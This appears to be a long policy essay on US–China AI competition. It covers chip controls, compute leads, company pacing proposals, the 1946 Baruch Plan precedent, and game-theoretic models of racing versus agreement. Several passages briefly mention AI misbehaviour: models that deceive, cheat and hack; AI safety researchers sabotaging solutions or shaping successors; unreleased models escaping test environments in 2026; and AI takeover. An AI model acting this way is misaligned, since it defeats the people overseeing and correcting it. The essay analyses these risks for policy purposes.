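A model by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt, which Tadepalli uses, gives a rough size for this effect. In it, software progress is proportional to research labour to the power of 0.55 times research compute to the power of 0.45. If two countries had equally productive researchers, the one with six times as much research compute would improve its software 2.2 times as fast, and with twelve times as much, 3.1 times as fast. As AI systems take over more of the research, labour will also depend on compute, and the advantage will grow.

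If Kaplan is right, the value of chip controls therefore depends more on secrecy. If new algorithms reach China within months, Chinese companies will benefit from experiments that American companies paid for. If the algorithms stay secret, the American lead could grow well beyond the 7 to 10 months that the formula gives for ratios of 6 and 12.

### Would American companies spend the lead?

No single company can use the country's lead to gain time for safety work. American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Amodei, quoted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). A company that stopped for seven months would fall behind its American rivals long before a Chinese company caught up, and those rivals would keep American AI development moving at almost full speed. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by 1,386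 employees of frontier AI companies, describes the same competitive pressure on both companies and countries. Its signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for slowing down together.

Financial incentives add to the pressure. Karpf (2026) notes in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that when Amodei published his September essay, Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public and promoting a potential market of $30 trillion. Karpf agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives make AI more dangerous and concludes that the industry should not regulate itself.

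In November, Anthropic nevertheless postponed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Pretraining is the stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text. The company mainly wanted time to improve its alignment work and the security of its model weights, and said no safety incident had prompted the delay. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in such a close race.

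Modelling by the AI Futures Project found that the six-week delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, which Lifland thinks is a slight underestimate. The gain is still only about one day for every two or three weeks of delay, probably because Anthropic's researchers kept working and can start the postponed run with better methods. But the estimate does not measure the benefit of six weeks' work on security, which also protects the American lead by making the next model harder to steal.

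Anthropic has also promised, as an experiment, to wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it for research on capabilities. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, considers this hopelessly inadequate. Häggström assumes that six more generations of models would follow once AI began to improve itself rapidly, so the waits would total 84 days.

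Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait of 60 to 90 days. Gould and Bostock (2026) tested the idea with the AI Futures Project's model in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*. They found that the wait has a limited effect because researchers can keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse.

A limit on research compute would gain more time. In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Larsen and Dean (2026) propose that companies disclose how they use their compute, let an independent auditor check the figures, and move most of their research compute to serving customers and safety work. In their example, a company starts with 64 percent of its compute in capabilities research and 4 percent in other research. They estimate that capping capabilities research at 15 percent from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by about a year.

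| Measure | What it would delay | Modelled delay |
|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities | 2 to 3 days |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60 to 90-day wait for every new model | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| 60-day wait for every new model | Superintelligence | 126 days |
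| 15 percent cap on capabilities research | Intelligence explosion | About 1 year |

All these estimates come from the AI Futures Project or its model, so an error in the model could affect most of them. They also measure delays to different events. But the differences are large enough to suggest that American companies have so far offered to use only days or weeks of a lead of several months. The cap's one-year delay would be longer than the lead that chips alone would provide at any ratio in Rhodium Group's scenarios. American companies could accept that delay and stay ahead only if they also kept their algorithms secret or if China slowed down with them.

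### Rules that would make companies slow down

No American law requires AI companies to use any of their lead for safety work. Amodei argued in 2025 that getting American companies to do this was the easier half of the problem, since one law could bind all of them but not a Chinese company. In his September essay, he acknowledges that some forms of coordination between companies are legally difficult without government support.

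Lifland and colleagues propose requiring AI companies to devote minimum shares of their compute to certain uses. For example, companies might have to use at least 70 percent to serve outside customers and at least 25 percent for safety research, which would leave at most 5 percent for everything else. Companies would have to publish nearly all the code and results from the safety share, so any company that used it to improve capabilities would give its discoveries to competitors. Auditors therefore would not have to decide what counts as safety research. They think the government could impose such requirements today with almost no preparation, although preparation would make them cheaper and more effective.

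OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed a limit on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before its later training. Companies would agree not to go below a certain loss until they reached a particular milestone in understanding and monitoring AI. Kaplan welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's own figures, but warned that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, add that developers could cheat. For instance, a very capable model that never used the letter Z would predict ordinary text badly and so seem weaker than it was.

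Outsiders would also need to see what companies are doing. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* gives figures on how much AI research AI performs, how well people oversee AI agents, and how the company divides its compute. Anthropic gave METR much greater access, but then redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that this evidence could help other developers. Secrecy protects the lead over China but makes it harder for the public to check whether a company is using that lead for safety work.

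### What safety work could be done in the time

Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models then were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous AI. He compares studying them for that purpose to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers can study that behavior directly. He believes an extra year or two of such work could greatly reduce the risk of a disaster.

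Several months would be enough for companies to protect their model weights better, give independent evaluators access to their training processes, and improve the systems that monitor AI agents. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Fortune (2026) in September that companies needed to use any additional time for "serious preventative controls", which still seemed to be missing. He also wanted predictable slowdowns that outsiders could verify, instead of each company deciding when to slow down.

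American companies can also use part of their compute lead directly for safety research. If they permanently moved a quarter of their compute to it, a compute ratio of 6 would fall to 4.5, and their lead time would fall from 7.4 months to 6.2. This loss of about five weeks would occur only once. Their algorithms would also improve somewhat more slowly, but they would still lose much less of their lead than if they stopped work for months.

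Plan B relies on AI systems to do much of the safety research, and they could achieve far more in a short time than human researchers alone. But systems capable enough to solve the problem may also be able to sabotage the solution. Lifland and colleagues suggest letting companies use only models that finished training about nine months earlier for AI research, partly to delay the point at which a model could secretly shape its successor. Anthropic's 14-day wait applies only to capabilities research, so its newest model can start on safety research immediately. This gives safety research a short head start, but the research then relies on a model that nobody has had long to study.

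Lifland does not believe that researchers, even with help from AI, are only a year or two from knowing how to align superintelligent AI with high confidence. If the work takes many years, no plausible compute lead is long enough. Larsen and Dean would therefore use the year their cap might provide to set up a more durable arrangement such as Plan A. The United States would again need China's consent, but it could still bargain with its chips even if the gap between the two countries' best models had closed.

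## The American atomic monopoly of 1945 to 1949 as a precedent

The United States has tried once before to trade a temporary technological advantage for an agreement. It was the only country with nuclear weapons from July 1945, when it tested the first atomic bomb, until August 1949, when the Soviet Union tested its own. In 1946 American officials offered to give up this monopoly in return for international control of atomic energy. The Soviet Union refused, and a nuclear arms race followed.

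In September 1944 Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who managed American wartime science, warned that the American lead in atomic weapons would last no more than three or four years, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. A year later Bush drafted a plan for giving up the bomb in stages, and Secretary of State James Byrnes adopted a version of it. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021), which looks to the negotiations over the bomb for lessons about AI, reports that Byrnes had earlier taken a harder line but changed his mind when he realised that the bomb was not helping him in other talks with the Soviets.

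### The Acheson-Lilienthal report

In January 1946 Byrnes asked a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson, to work out a policy. The committee turned to consultants led by David Lilienthal, a senior public official, and Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb. In March the consultants delivered *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), which historians call the Acheson-Lilienthal report.

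The consultants did not believe that inspectors could police dangerous plants while governments owned them. They proposed that a United Nations Atomic Development Authority own the world's uranium mines and every plant that could make material for bombs. Countries could still do research and run power stations under licence. Any dangerous plant the authority did not own would be a violation in itself, so inspectors would not have to judge its owner's intentions.

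The authority would also spread its plants across many countries. If a government seized the plants on its territory, everyone would know that it was preparing for war, and other governments could take over the plants in their own countries.

In its section on the transition, Atomic Archive's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* predicted that the situation would change profoundly within five to twenty years whatever Washington did, and acknowledged that an agreement would probably end the American monopoly sooner. American negotiators would first explain some secret theory so that other delegations could understand the proposal. Once countries had ratified a charter, an international authority would take control of raw materials. American factories, stockpiles and bombs would follow on a schedule left to negotiators.

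The Acheson-Lilienthal Report reassured American readers that if its plan for international control collapsed partway through, the bombs and factories would still be in the United States. A Soviet reader could find the same passage alarming, because the Soviet Union would then have opened its mines to foreigners and still have no bomb.

### Baruch's changes and the Soviet reply

President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American proposal to the United Nations. Baruch was allowed to change the proposal, and he did so. In his speech of 14 June 1946, reproduced in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), he called for "immediate, swift, and sure punishment" of violators and said that no great power should be able to veto the punishment in the Security Council. He argued that a country which seized one of the proposed international authority's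 plants might have a bomb within 12 months, leaving little time for debate.

The veto dominated the negotiations, although Acheson, the columnist Walter Lippmann and Commerce Secretary Henry Wallace thought it hardly mattered. They pointed out that if a great power broke the treaty, the others could act against it with or without the Security Council. Baruch had told the public that the issue was vital, which made it hard for him to compromise.

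The order of concessions mattered more. Baruch wanted an early survey of uranium and thorium deposits, including Soviet ones. The United States would stop making bombs, dispose of its existing ones and hand over its methods only after the control system and its penalties were working. Wallace objected that Moscow's only two bargaining advantages were American ignorance of its scientific progress and of its uranium, and that it would have to give up both before Washington decided whether to continue. Zaidi and Dafoe describe this as a hidden American veto, since the United States could leave after the early stages having given up very little.

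Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko proposed the reverse order. *Australian Delegation, United Nations, to Department of External Affairs* (1946), a cable sent that evening, summarises his draft. Countries would promise not to make or use atomic weapons and would destroy all their stocks within three months. Committees would meanwhile discuss how to police production, punish violations and share scientific information. The United States would therefore have disarmed before anyone knew how inspection would work.

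| Plan | Early steps | When America gives up its bombs | Response to violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Acheson-Lilienthal, March 1946 | The authority takes control of raw materials | Late, on a schedule to be negotiated | Other countries see the warning and act |
| Baruch, June 1946 | A survey of raw materials, including Soviet ones | After controls and penalties are working | Swift punishment, with no veto |
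| Gromyko, June 1946 | A ban on making and using atomic weapons | Within three months | National laws, with the veto kept |

Moscow later softened its formal position on inspection. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* draws on cables between Stalin and his foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov. In November, Stalin approved a proposal for special inspection bodies within the Security Council system, where the Soviet Union had a veto. A Soviet scientific adviser had warned a month earlier that his country appeared to oppose all verification, so the change may have been mostly for show.

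In late December 1946, the UN Atomic Energy Commission endorsed Baruch's plan by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The plan still needed approval from the Security Council, where the Soviet Union could veto it. OSTI's *international control*, an official American history, says the plan had effectively failed by early 1947.

### Arguments for using the monopoly while it lasted

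Other Americans wanted to threaten or attack the Soviet Union before it had a bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe name the generals Henry Arnold, Carl Spaatz and Curtis LeMay among those who favoured force. In 1947 the political scientist James Burnham proposed subverting the Soviet state and, if that failed, bombing its military targets. In 1949 the military analyst George Fielding Eliot suggested an ultimatum: the Soviet Union would accept the Baruch Plan or the United States would bomb its atomic facilities.

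The philosopher Bertrand Russell, previously known as a pacifist, made a similar argument. Perkins (1994) distinguishes between calling for war and calling for war only if the Soviets refused certain terms. On Perkins's reading, Russell hoped that the threat alone would make Moscow accept international control or a world government. Someone who heard one of Russell's speeches remembered him going further and saying that America had to attack before the Soviet Union got the bomb.

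Eliot's ultimatum and the conditional version of Russell's argument have the same structure as Goldstein and Salib's proposal to threaten China with throttling. In each case, the stronger country uses a threat that it will soon be unable to make, and the aim is an agreement that restrains both sides. The great difference is that Washington could carry out a threat to withhold chips without killing anyone, and could reverse it later.

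The American government never issued such an ultimatum, partly because it lacked the means to act on one. It had 13 atomic bombs at the end of 1947 and about 50 in 1948, and its planners had too little intelligence about Soviet facilities to know where to aim them. The Soviet army still had 175 divisions after demobilising and could probably have occupied much of Europe in response. Zaidi and Dafoe roughly estimate that millions of people would have died.

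Public opinion was also against preventive war. Americans wanted their soldiers home, and Gentile notes that military leaders were often cryptic about preventive war because striking first went against an American ideal. Many officials thought alliances and economic aid could contain Soviet expansion, and most believed they had plenty of time.

Open discussion of preventive war grew only after the Soviet test. TIME's *Background For War* (1950) summarised the case for such a war, which was that American superiority in atomic weapons "will never be greater than at present". By then the Soviet Union had a bomb, so an attack would have been more dangerous than at any point during the monopoly.

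### Why the talks failed

Zaidi and Dafoe consider several causes to have each been enough to make the Baruch Plan fail. The hardest to overcome was Stalin's determination to have a bomb. He had begun a crash programme in August 1945, ten months before Baruch presented the plan. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given up the bomb, and that Stalin knew Truman would not give up his weapons either. This is one participant's recollection, and historians know much less about Soviet decisions than American ones, but it fits what the Soviet government was doing at the time.

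If Gromyko was right, a fairer order of concessions would not have saved the talks. Baruch's changes made the American offer less attractive, but the Acheson-Lilienthal report had already scheduled raw materials near the beginning and bombs near the end. Any schedule faced the same difficulty, because only one country had the weapons. The United States was also offering to give up a weapon it relied on to deter a Soviet invasion of Europe, having sent most of its army home.

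The Soviets feared inspection because it would have given American planners a list of Soviet atomic sites, which they lacked, while American generals were talking about bombing those sites. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that any monitoring could have told Washington enough without seeming to Moscow like a threat to the Soviet state's survival. In a speech reported in Papers Past's *Atomic Energy Control*, Gromyko instead argued publicly that Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection and that only cooperation could guarantee peace.

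Spying harmed the talks as well. According to the Rising Powers Initiative's summary of a history by Campbell Craig and Sergey Radchenko, cooperation became politically suicidal for Truman, especially once the public learned of Soviet atomic spies. Zaidi and Dafoe are more cautious, because historians disagree about how much espionage affected American policy. Spying certainly helped Soviet scientists, and so shortened the monopoly that Washington was using to bargain.

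American leaders also thought they had longer than they did. Gordin collects American forecasts in *How Long Until Armageddon?*. In November 1945 General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, told the Senate that the Soviets would probably need 15 to 20 years to build a bomb if they worked in complete secrecy. The physicists Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz estimated in 1946 that another country could build one in five years. In September 1948 the CIA put the most probable date for a Soviet bomb at mid-1953 and the earliest possible date at mid-1950. The Soviets tested their first bomb 11 months later.

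Groves's confidence seemed well founded because a secret American-led trust controlled 97 percent of the world's known uranium. The shortage slowed the Soviet project considerably, but uranium turned out to be fairly common once people searched for it. Groves also judged the Soviet economy by what it could do in normal conditions, whereas Stalin was willing to starve civilian industry and plunder factories in occupied Europe. None of the main forecasts explicitly allowed for espionage.

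This confidence made American officials less worried about an arms race and so less willing to make concessions. A better forecast might have led to a better offer, but Zaidi and Dafoe think that more alarm about Soviet progress, combined with better intelligence, would also have made a preventive strike more likely.

### What carries over to chips

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons about AI from nuclear history. Hatz finds that the comparison can be useful even where the technologies differ, because past failures can show which conditions a new proposal would need to meet. In one of these works, Boudreaux and colleagues conclude from the Baruch Plan that a rival will not consider an agreement fair if it locks in the other side's lead.

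The order of inspection and concessions therefore matters for chips too. China benefits from outsiders' uncertainty about its total compute, as the Soviet Union benefited from American ignorance of its uranium supplies. If the United States asked to count Huawei's chips before relaxing any export controls or opening its own data centres to inspection, it would be repeating the order proposed in the Baruch Plan.

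China already has capable models and large data centres, so it and the United States could open theirs to inspectors on the same day, an option the negotiators of 1946 did not have. Zaidi and Dafoe think a symmetrical bargain might have been easier to find in the 1940s if the two sides had been equally powerful. The United States and China are not equal in compute, but they are much closer to it than the United States and the Soviet Union were in 1946, when only the United States had atomic bombs.

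Because chips are commercial products, Washington can also trade access to them for concessions in small steps. It can license sales in instalments or let Chinese companies rent chips, and stop if China misbehaves, which it could not have done with atomic bombs and the Soviet Union. The disadvantage is that American companies profit from chip sales and press the government to allow them whether or not China concedes anything, whereas the atomic industry of 1946 belonged to the state.

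AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (2025) emphasises that a chip advantage is a matter of degree. Even one crude nuclear weapon transforms a country's position, while AI becomes more valuable gradually as it improves. No single Chinese chip will end the American advantage as the Soviet test of August 1949 ended the atomic monopoly. Washington can give up part of its lead and keep the rest, which makes compromise easier, but it may also never get a clear signal that its advantage is ending. The article concedes that superintelligence might give its creator a lasting advantage, which would make the comparison with the bomb closer.

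The same article argues that AI has no ingredient as easy to control as plutonium or enriched uranium, because smugglers move chips and Chinese firms can eventually learn to make them. Groves's control of uranium did not last either, which weakens the contrast. In some ways lithography is a stronger choke point, because extreme ultraviolet machines can't be found by prospecting, as uranium can. But forecasts that China will remain short of these machines or of memory could repeat Groves's mistake if they assume that China will make only an ordinary commercial effort.

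Gordin also warns about vague forecasts. People who said the Soviets needed "five years" sometimes meant to build a reactor, sometimes to conduct a test and sometimes to build a stockpile, and many repeated the same number as the years passed. A prediction that China will catch up in chips is just as unclear unless the forecaster specifies whether that means a prototype, a competitive chip or enough chips to match American compute.

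The precedent of Soviet espionage applies most directly to plans that would use a lead for safety research. In another work that Hatz reviews, Toby Ord cites Soviet spying to argue that even wartime secrecy would not keep rival AI teams far behind, and that a developer who left safety work until the end would have very little time for it. A lead in hardware is harder to steal, however, because a rival that steals algorithms still needs chips to run them.

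Inspection may be harder now. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) that civilian and military AI are often functionally identical, so inspectors would need access to both economic and military secrets. Nuclear plants were easier to tell apart from the rest of industry.

The case for attacking before the advantage ends is much weaker than it was in the 1940s, because China has nuclear weapons. James Fearon argues in the same collection that even a country with a huge advantage from AI could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival. Karl Mueller adds that leaders act on what they believe, so a government that wrongly expected AI to disarm it might still attack.

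CoCom, the committee through which the United States and its allies restricted exports to the Soviet bloc, may be a better precedent for chip controls than the atomic monopoly. According to *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), such regimes tend to expand, which weakens enforcement and tempts members to defect. CoCom did not keep key technologies from the Soviet Union, and the article finds the present controls similarly porous.

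The nuclear agreements that followed the end of the monopoly were more modest. Signore Galilei's *The failed plan to centralize the world’s nukes* (2026) notes that the International Atomic Energy Agency, founded in 1957, was far weaker than the authority Baruch had proposed, and suggests that a limited agency with specific tasks may be more achievable than an international monopoly. Boudreaux and colleagues attribute the later Non-Proliferation Treaty to each superpower's ability by then to destroy the other, which gave both an interest in stopping the spread of nuclear weapons.

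On that account, equality did more for nuclear agreement than American superiority had, so a deal on AI may still be possible after the chip advantage ends. But by then the number of bombs had grown from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 in 1959, and additional bombs matter less once a country can survive an attack and retaliate. Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which more capable AI stops being worth having, so two equal rivals might have less reason to stop building it than the nuclear powers had to stop building bombs.

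## Whether a closing window favours racing or cooperating

Two equal rivals might have little reason to stop building AI, so the United States has a reason to use its chip advantage before China catches up. Among people who agree on this, some want the United States to race to build advanced AI before China can, and others want it to make an agreement with China while it still has chips to bargain with.

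### The two arguments

*Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) defines a country as racing if its main goal in AI policy is to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI) before anyone else. AGI is AI at least as capable as the most competent people at every kind of mental work. A country that races avoids rules that would slow its own developers and tries to slow its rivals' developers. Chip controls are therefore part of racing, but they are also part of Amodei's plan for slowing down, so supporting them does not show which approach someone favours.

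Supporters of racing expect the American lead to shrink and believe that whoever builds advanced AI first will gain a lasting advantage. They think an agreement would not protect the United States, because China could break its promises once it was stronger. They also think racing adds little risk of losing control of AI, either because American developers are careful or because China would take the same risks anyway. President Trump summarised this view in September 2026 when he wrote that whoever wins AI, wins. Leavy (2026) agreed in *Anthropic’s AI slowdown plan is a gift to China* and called slowing down "an act of painful self-sabotage".

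Supporters of cooperation also expect the lead to shrink. They argue that American bargaining power is highest now and that an agreement will be harder to verify later. They also think a race has no safe end, because the leader would still have to deal with its rival. Marsh expects handing control to superhuman AI would probably lead to an AI takeover. Marsh also expects that sabotaging the rival would gain much less time than a deal and could start a world war.

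Some supporters of cooperation accept that being first would be decisive. Goldstein and Salib, writing for Lawfare, thought the winner might gain unassailable military dominance. They opposed racing partly because the country that came second could face annihilation.

| Premise | Supporters of racing | Supporters of cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| The American lead will shrink | Accept | Accept |
| The first country to build advanced AI gains a lasting advantage | Accept | Divided |
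| Washington cannot rely on China's later promises | Accept | Accept, unless inspectors can check them |
| Racing adds little risk of losing control | Accept | Reject |
| American bargaining power is highest now | Can accept, but would use the lead differently | Accept |
| Delay makes verification harder | Can accept | Accept |
| A race has no safe end | Reject | Accept |

Much of the dispute therefore concerns how dangerous a race would be and whether anything could make an agreement last.

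### Whether now is the best time to bargain

Whether the lead shrinks depends partly on American policy. In Rhodium Group's scenarios, the compute ratio in 2030 ranges from 3 to 17. Chhabra (2025) told a Senate committee that access to AI chips and the tools for making them was the "most significant, controllable factor" that could let China catch up. If Washington can control that factor, it can keep the window open for longer, and would then have less need to race or make concessions immediately.

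*America First*, a 2026 essay, says that no other country can produce a frontier model, and asks whether the United States could therefore slow down alone. Astral Codex Ten argues that safety measures would not make America lose the race, and estimates that a tenfold advantage in compute amounts to a lead of one to two years. Wang's and Chhabra's estimates of a six-to-nine-month lead in models would allow less time, though even six months is enough for some precautions.

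American bargaining power may peak slightly later than supporters of cooperation assume, because strict enforcement would raise the ratio of American to Chinese compute in 2027 and Chinese leaders may grow more worried about AI. A government that cared only about getting the best terms might wait a year or two to negotiate.

The main reason not to wait is that verification would get harder. At the present growth rate, inspectors would have to account for about six times as much compute after a two-year delay, and more of it would come from Chinese factories. Tools for checking chips should improve, but progress has been slow so far.

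AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* argues that governments could begin with simple methods, such as having inspectors work alongside staff in laboratories and data centres, question them about their work and examine the hardware. Hiding a large training run from the inspectors would be extremely difficult. But these methods would not uncover undeclared sites, and delay would give a government time to build more of them.

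### How much danger racing adds

Supporters of racing can argue that slowing AI development would also slow safety research, which depends on powerful models. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that racing leaves researchers less time to work with each generation of models. If it doubles the speed of development, they have half as long before a more capable generation arrives. Much safety research also consists of measuring how dangerous a model is, which is of little use to a developer that cannot risk stopping.

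Better safety research would not remove every danger. People could misuse an AI system that did exactly what they wanted, and a rival could start a war to prevent a country from building one. Laws and treaties might reduce these risks, but speeding up AI research does not speed up legislatures or negotiators as much.

In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) worry especially about AI that does AI research without human help. They imagine 10,000 copies of an AI researcher, each working 100 times as fast as a person. Even if this sped up progress only tenfold, a decade of AI development would take a year. They think people who started this process at full speed would probably lose control of it.

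Nobody can safely test that prediction. But AI has already sped up research at Anthropic, and in 2026 several companies' unreleased models escaped their test environments. Both facts make it harder to believe that racing adds little risk.

Supporters of racing can still argue that American restraint would achieve nothing if China raced anyway. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum examine this argument by giving each country numerical payoffs, where a higher number is better for that country. They warn that the order of the numbers matters more than their size.

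| What happens | Payoff in the case for racing | After adding the dangers of a race | After also doubting that being first is decisive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither country races | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| This country races alone | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Both countries race | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Only the other country races | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The case for racing rests on a prisoner's dilemma, in which each country does better by racing whatever the other does, even though both would prefer that neither raced. Taking the dangers of racing into account makes a race worse but doesn't remove the dilemma. If being first is also less valuable than assumed, a country gains nothing by racing alone, and mutual restraint can last.

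That restraint would be fragile. With the payoffs in the last column, a country never does worse by racing, so even a slight suspicion that its rival will race would be a reason to race too. If racing alone were worth only 2.5, a country should hold back as long as it thought the chance of its rival racing was below one in three. Inspections would make restraint easier by reducing each country's suspicion of the other.

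Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also doubt that China is certain to race. In 2025 they noted that governments were investing relatively little in frontier AI and that researchers still moved between countries. They cited Ó hÉigeartaigh, who found no evidence in China's public rhetoric or investment that it was racing to AGI. Chan's account of Chinese policy in 2026 is similar. But if the United States raced openly, Chinese leaders might change their plans.

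A government's choice between racing and cooperating depends heavily on what it believes. In a mathematical model published by RAND, countries weigh the perceived benefit of being first against the perceived risks of speeding up. Root extended a related model to include risks that accumulate during the race, and found that these could create conditions for cooperation.

### The commitment problem

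The difficulty of trusting later promises is familiar from research on war. Fearon's 1995 article *Rationalist Explanations for War* showed that states can fail to settle even when they understand each other perfectly, because one of them would later have a reason to break the settlement and nobody could stop it.

Fearon gives the example of two gunslingers who each prefer peace to a gunfight but would most like to shoot the other in the back. People often keep agreements because they expect to need each other's cooperation again. That reason does not apply to the gunslingers, because the one who dies cannot retaliate. It would not apply in an AI race either if the winner could permanently overpower the loser.

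A shift in power creates a similar problem. A declining state may attack even if it never expects its rival to attack, because it fears the peace terms it would have to accept later. Fearon describes how German leaders in 1914 risked a wider war partly because they feared Russia's growing strength. Russia might have benefited from promising restraint in the Balkans, but nobody could have enforced that promise once Russia was stronger.

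In *War as a Commitment Problem*, Powell (2006) calculated the most a rising state can offer to avoid a fight. It can give up everything at stake today, plus whatever share it can credibly promise for the future. If its rival can get more than that by fighting, no offer is good enough.

Suppose the United States and China have one unit of benefits to divide now and another later, when China will be stronger. If the United States races now, it secures 0.9 of each unit but loses a total of 0.2 by racing, so it ends up with 1.6. China can offer it all of the first unit in return for not racing. But once China is stronger, it will leave the United States only 0.3 of the second, whatever it promised earlier. A deal is therefore worth at most 1.3 to the United States, which does better by racing.

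If China also loses 0.2 by racing, it ends up with nothing. It would gladly accept 0.3 and let the United States have 1.7, which would leave both better off than a race would. The deal fails only because China cannot make its promise believable.

The table shows what happens when one assumption changes at a time.

| Situation | American result from racing | American result from a deal | Better choice |
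|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.2 = 1.6 | 1 + 0.3 = 1.3 | Race |
| The risk of losing control raises the cost to 0.6 | 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.6 = 1.2 | 1 + 0.3 = 1.3 | Deal |
| An institution fixes the later American share at 0.7 | 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.2 = 1.6 | 1 + 0.7 = 1.7 | Deal |
| Racing secures only 0.5 of the later unit | 0.9 + 0.5 − 0.2 = 1.2 | 1 + 0.3 = 1.3 | Deal |
| China grows little stronger and would leave the United States 0.8 later | 0.9 + 0.9 − 0.2 = 1.6 | 1 + 0.8 = 1.8 | Deal |

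Powell's general rule is that bargaining breaks down when the shift in power is larger than what the two sides would save by agreeing. In the original example, what China can secure rises from 0 to 0.7, while the two countries would save only 0.4 by not racing. If the window were not closing, that small saving would make a deal worthwhile. A closing window therefore favours racing unless something makes a race more damaging or an agreement more reliable.

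Even a moderate risk of losing control can make an agreement better than racing. Suppose racing has some chance of destroying all the American benefits in both periods, in addition to the original cost of 0.2, while an agreement carries no such risk. The agreement would be better if that chance exceeded one in six. If losing control were as bad as winning everything would be good, the threshold would be about 8 percent.

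Even these thresholds are very high by the standards of the Manhattan Project. Hendrycks and colleagues recall that the physicist Arthur Compton would accept no more than a three-in-a-million chance that the first atomic explosion would ignite the atmosphere. They fear that officials in an AI race would accept a risk above 10 percent. In the example, an official who considered only national advantage could rationally accept such a risk.

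An agreement also has to reduce the risk rather than move it to a different laboratory. If racing and the agreement each carried a 10 percent chance of losing everything, racing would yield 1.42 and the agreement 1.17.

### What could make an agreement last

A reliable institution that fixed the later share would solve the commitment problem. Suppose the United States gets 0.7 of the later unit if the institution survives and 0.3 if it fails. With the original cost of racing, cooperating is better for the United States only if the institution has more than a 75 percent chance of surviving.

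The AI Futures Project gives Plan A about a 52 percent chance of lasting ten years without collapse or serious impairment. At those odds, the deal in the example would be worth about 1.51. The United States would still do better by racing unless the losses from a race exceeded 0.29.

The example also gives the United States all of the first unit, which China would probably refuse. An equal split in both periods would give the United States 1, so Washington should accept it only if racing reduced its payoff by more than 0.8. Fear of losing control could justify expecting a loss that large, but on the simplest assumptions racing would have to add about a one-in-three chance of losing control. Mutual inspections alone are therefore unlikely to persuade an American government that thinks racing is safe.

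Fearon notes that a rising state can benefit from limiting its own strength, because this may prevent an attack. For China, that could mean letting inspectors into SMIC's factories or accepting a cap on chip production. In the example, China gets 0.3 if it accepts such a limit and nothing if there is a race. China would prefer that the United States hold back without any limit on China, so it has an incentive to accept one only if it believes the United States would otherwise race.

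*Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay that applies Fearon's work to superintelligence, suggests two less familiar ways to make promises believable. Better lie detection could show whether leaders meant to keep a treaty. Developers could also build AI systems that refuse to help their own country overpower others. Nobody has yet shown that either technology works well enough, and a rival would need to confirm that nobody had secretly changed the AI systems.

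### China's choice to wait, concede or sabotage

If the United States neither races nor obtains an agreement, China has good reason to wait, because in the example it can take 0.7 of the second unit just by becoming stronger. It can therefore benefit from prolonging talks without accepting binding terms. American officials cannot easily distinguish such stalling from sincere but slow negotiation, especially while both governments are still discussing basic matters such as incident warnings.

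Waiting becomes dangerous for China if it believes the United States is about to gain a permanent advantage. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that China would respond if an American project tried to build superintelligence. The United States could dominate China if the project succeeded, and China could suffer along with everyone else if the American developers lost control of the system.

Hendrycks and colleagues predict that rivals would sabotage any project that threatened them in this way. They call the result **mutual assured AI malfunction**, after the mutual assured destruction that deters nuclear attacks. A government could begin by spying on a project and secretly damaging its training runs. It could then launch open cyberattacks on cooling systems or nearby power plants and, as a last resort, fire missiles at data centres.

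Moving data centres underground would not protect them reliably. Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that construction would take three to five times as long and bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars. Hackers and disloyal employees could still attack the project, and a rival could strike before it was finished.

The two-period example can include sabotage. Suppose a Chinese attack has a 60 percent chance of stopping the American bid. If the attack succeeds, the United States gets 0.3 of the second unit and China gets 0.7. Retaliation reduces China's payoff by 0.1 whether or not the attack succeeds. China then expects 0.26 from sabotage, compared with nothing if it lets the United States win. An agreement that fixes the later American share at 0.7 would give China 0.3, so China would prefer to concede if Washington offered those terms.

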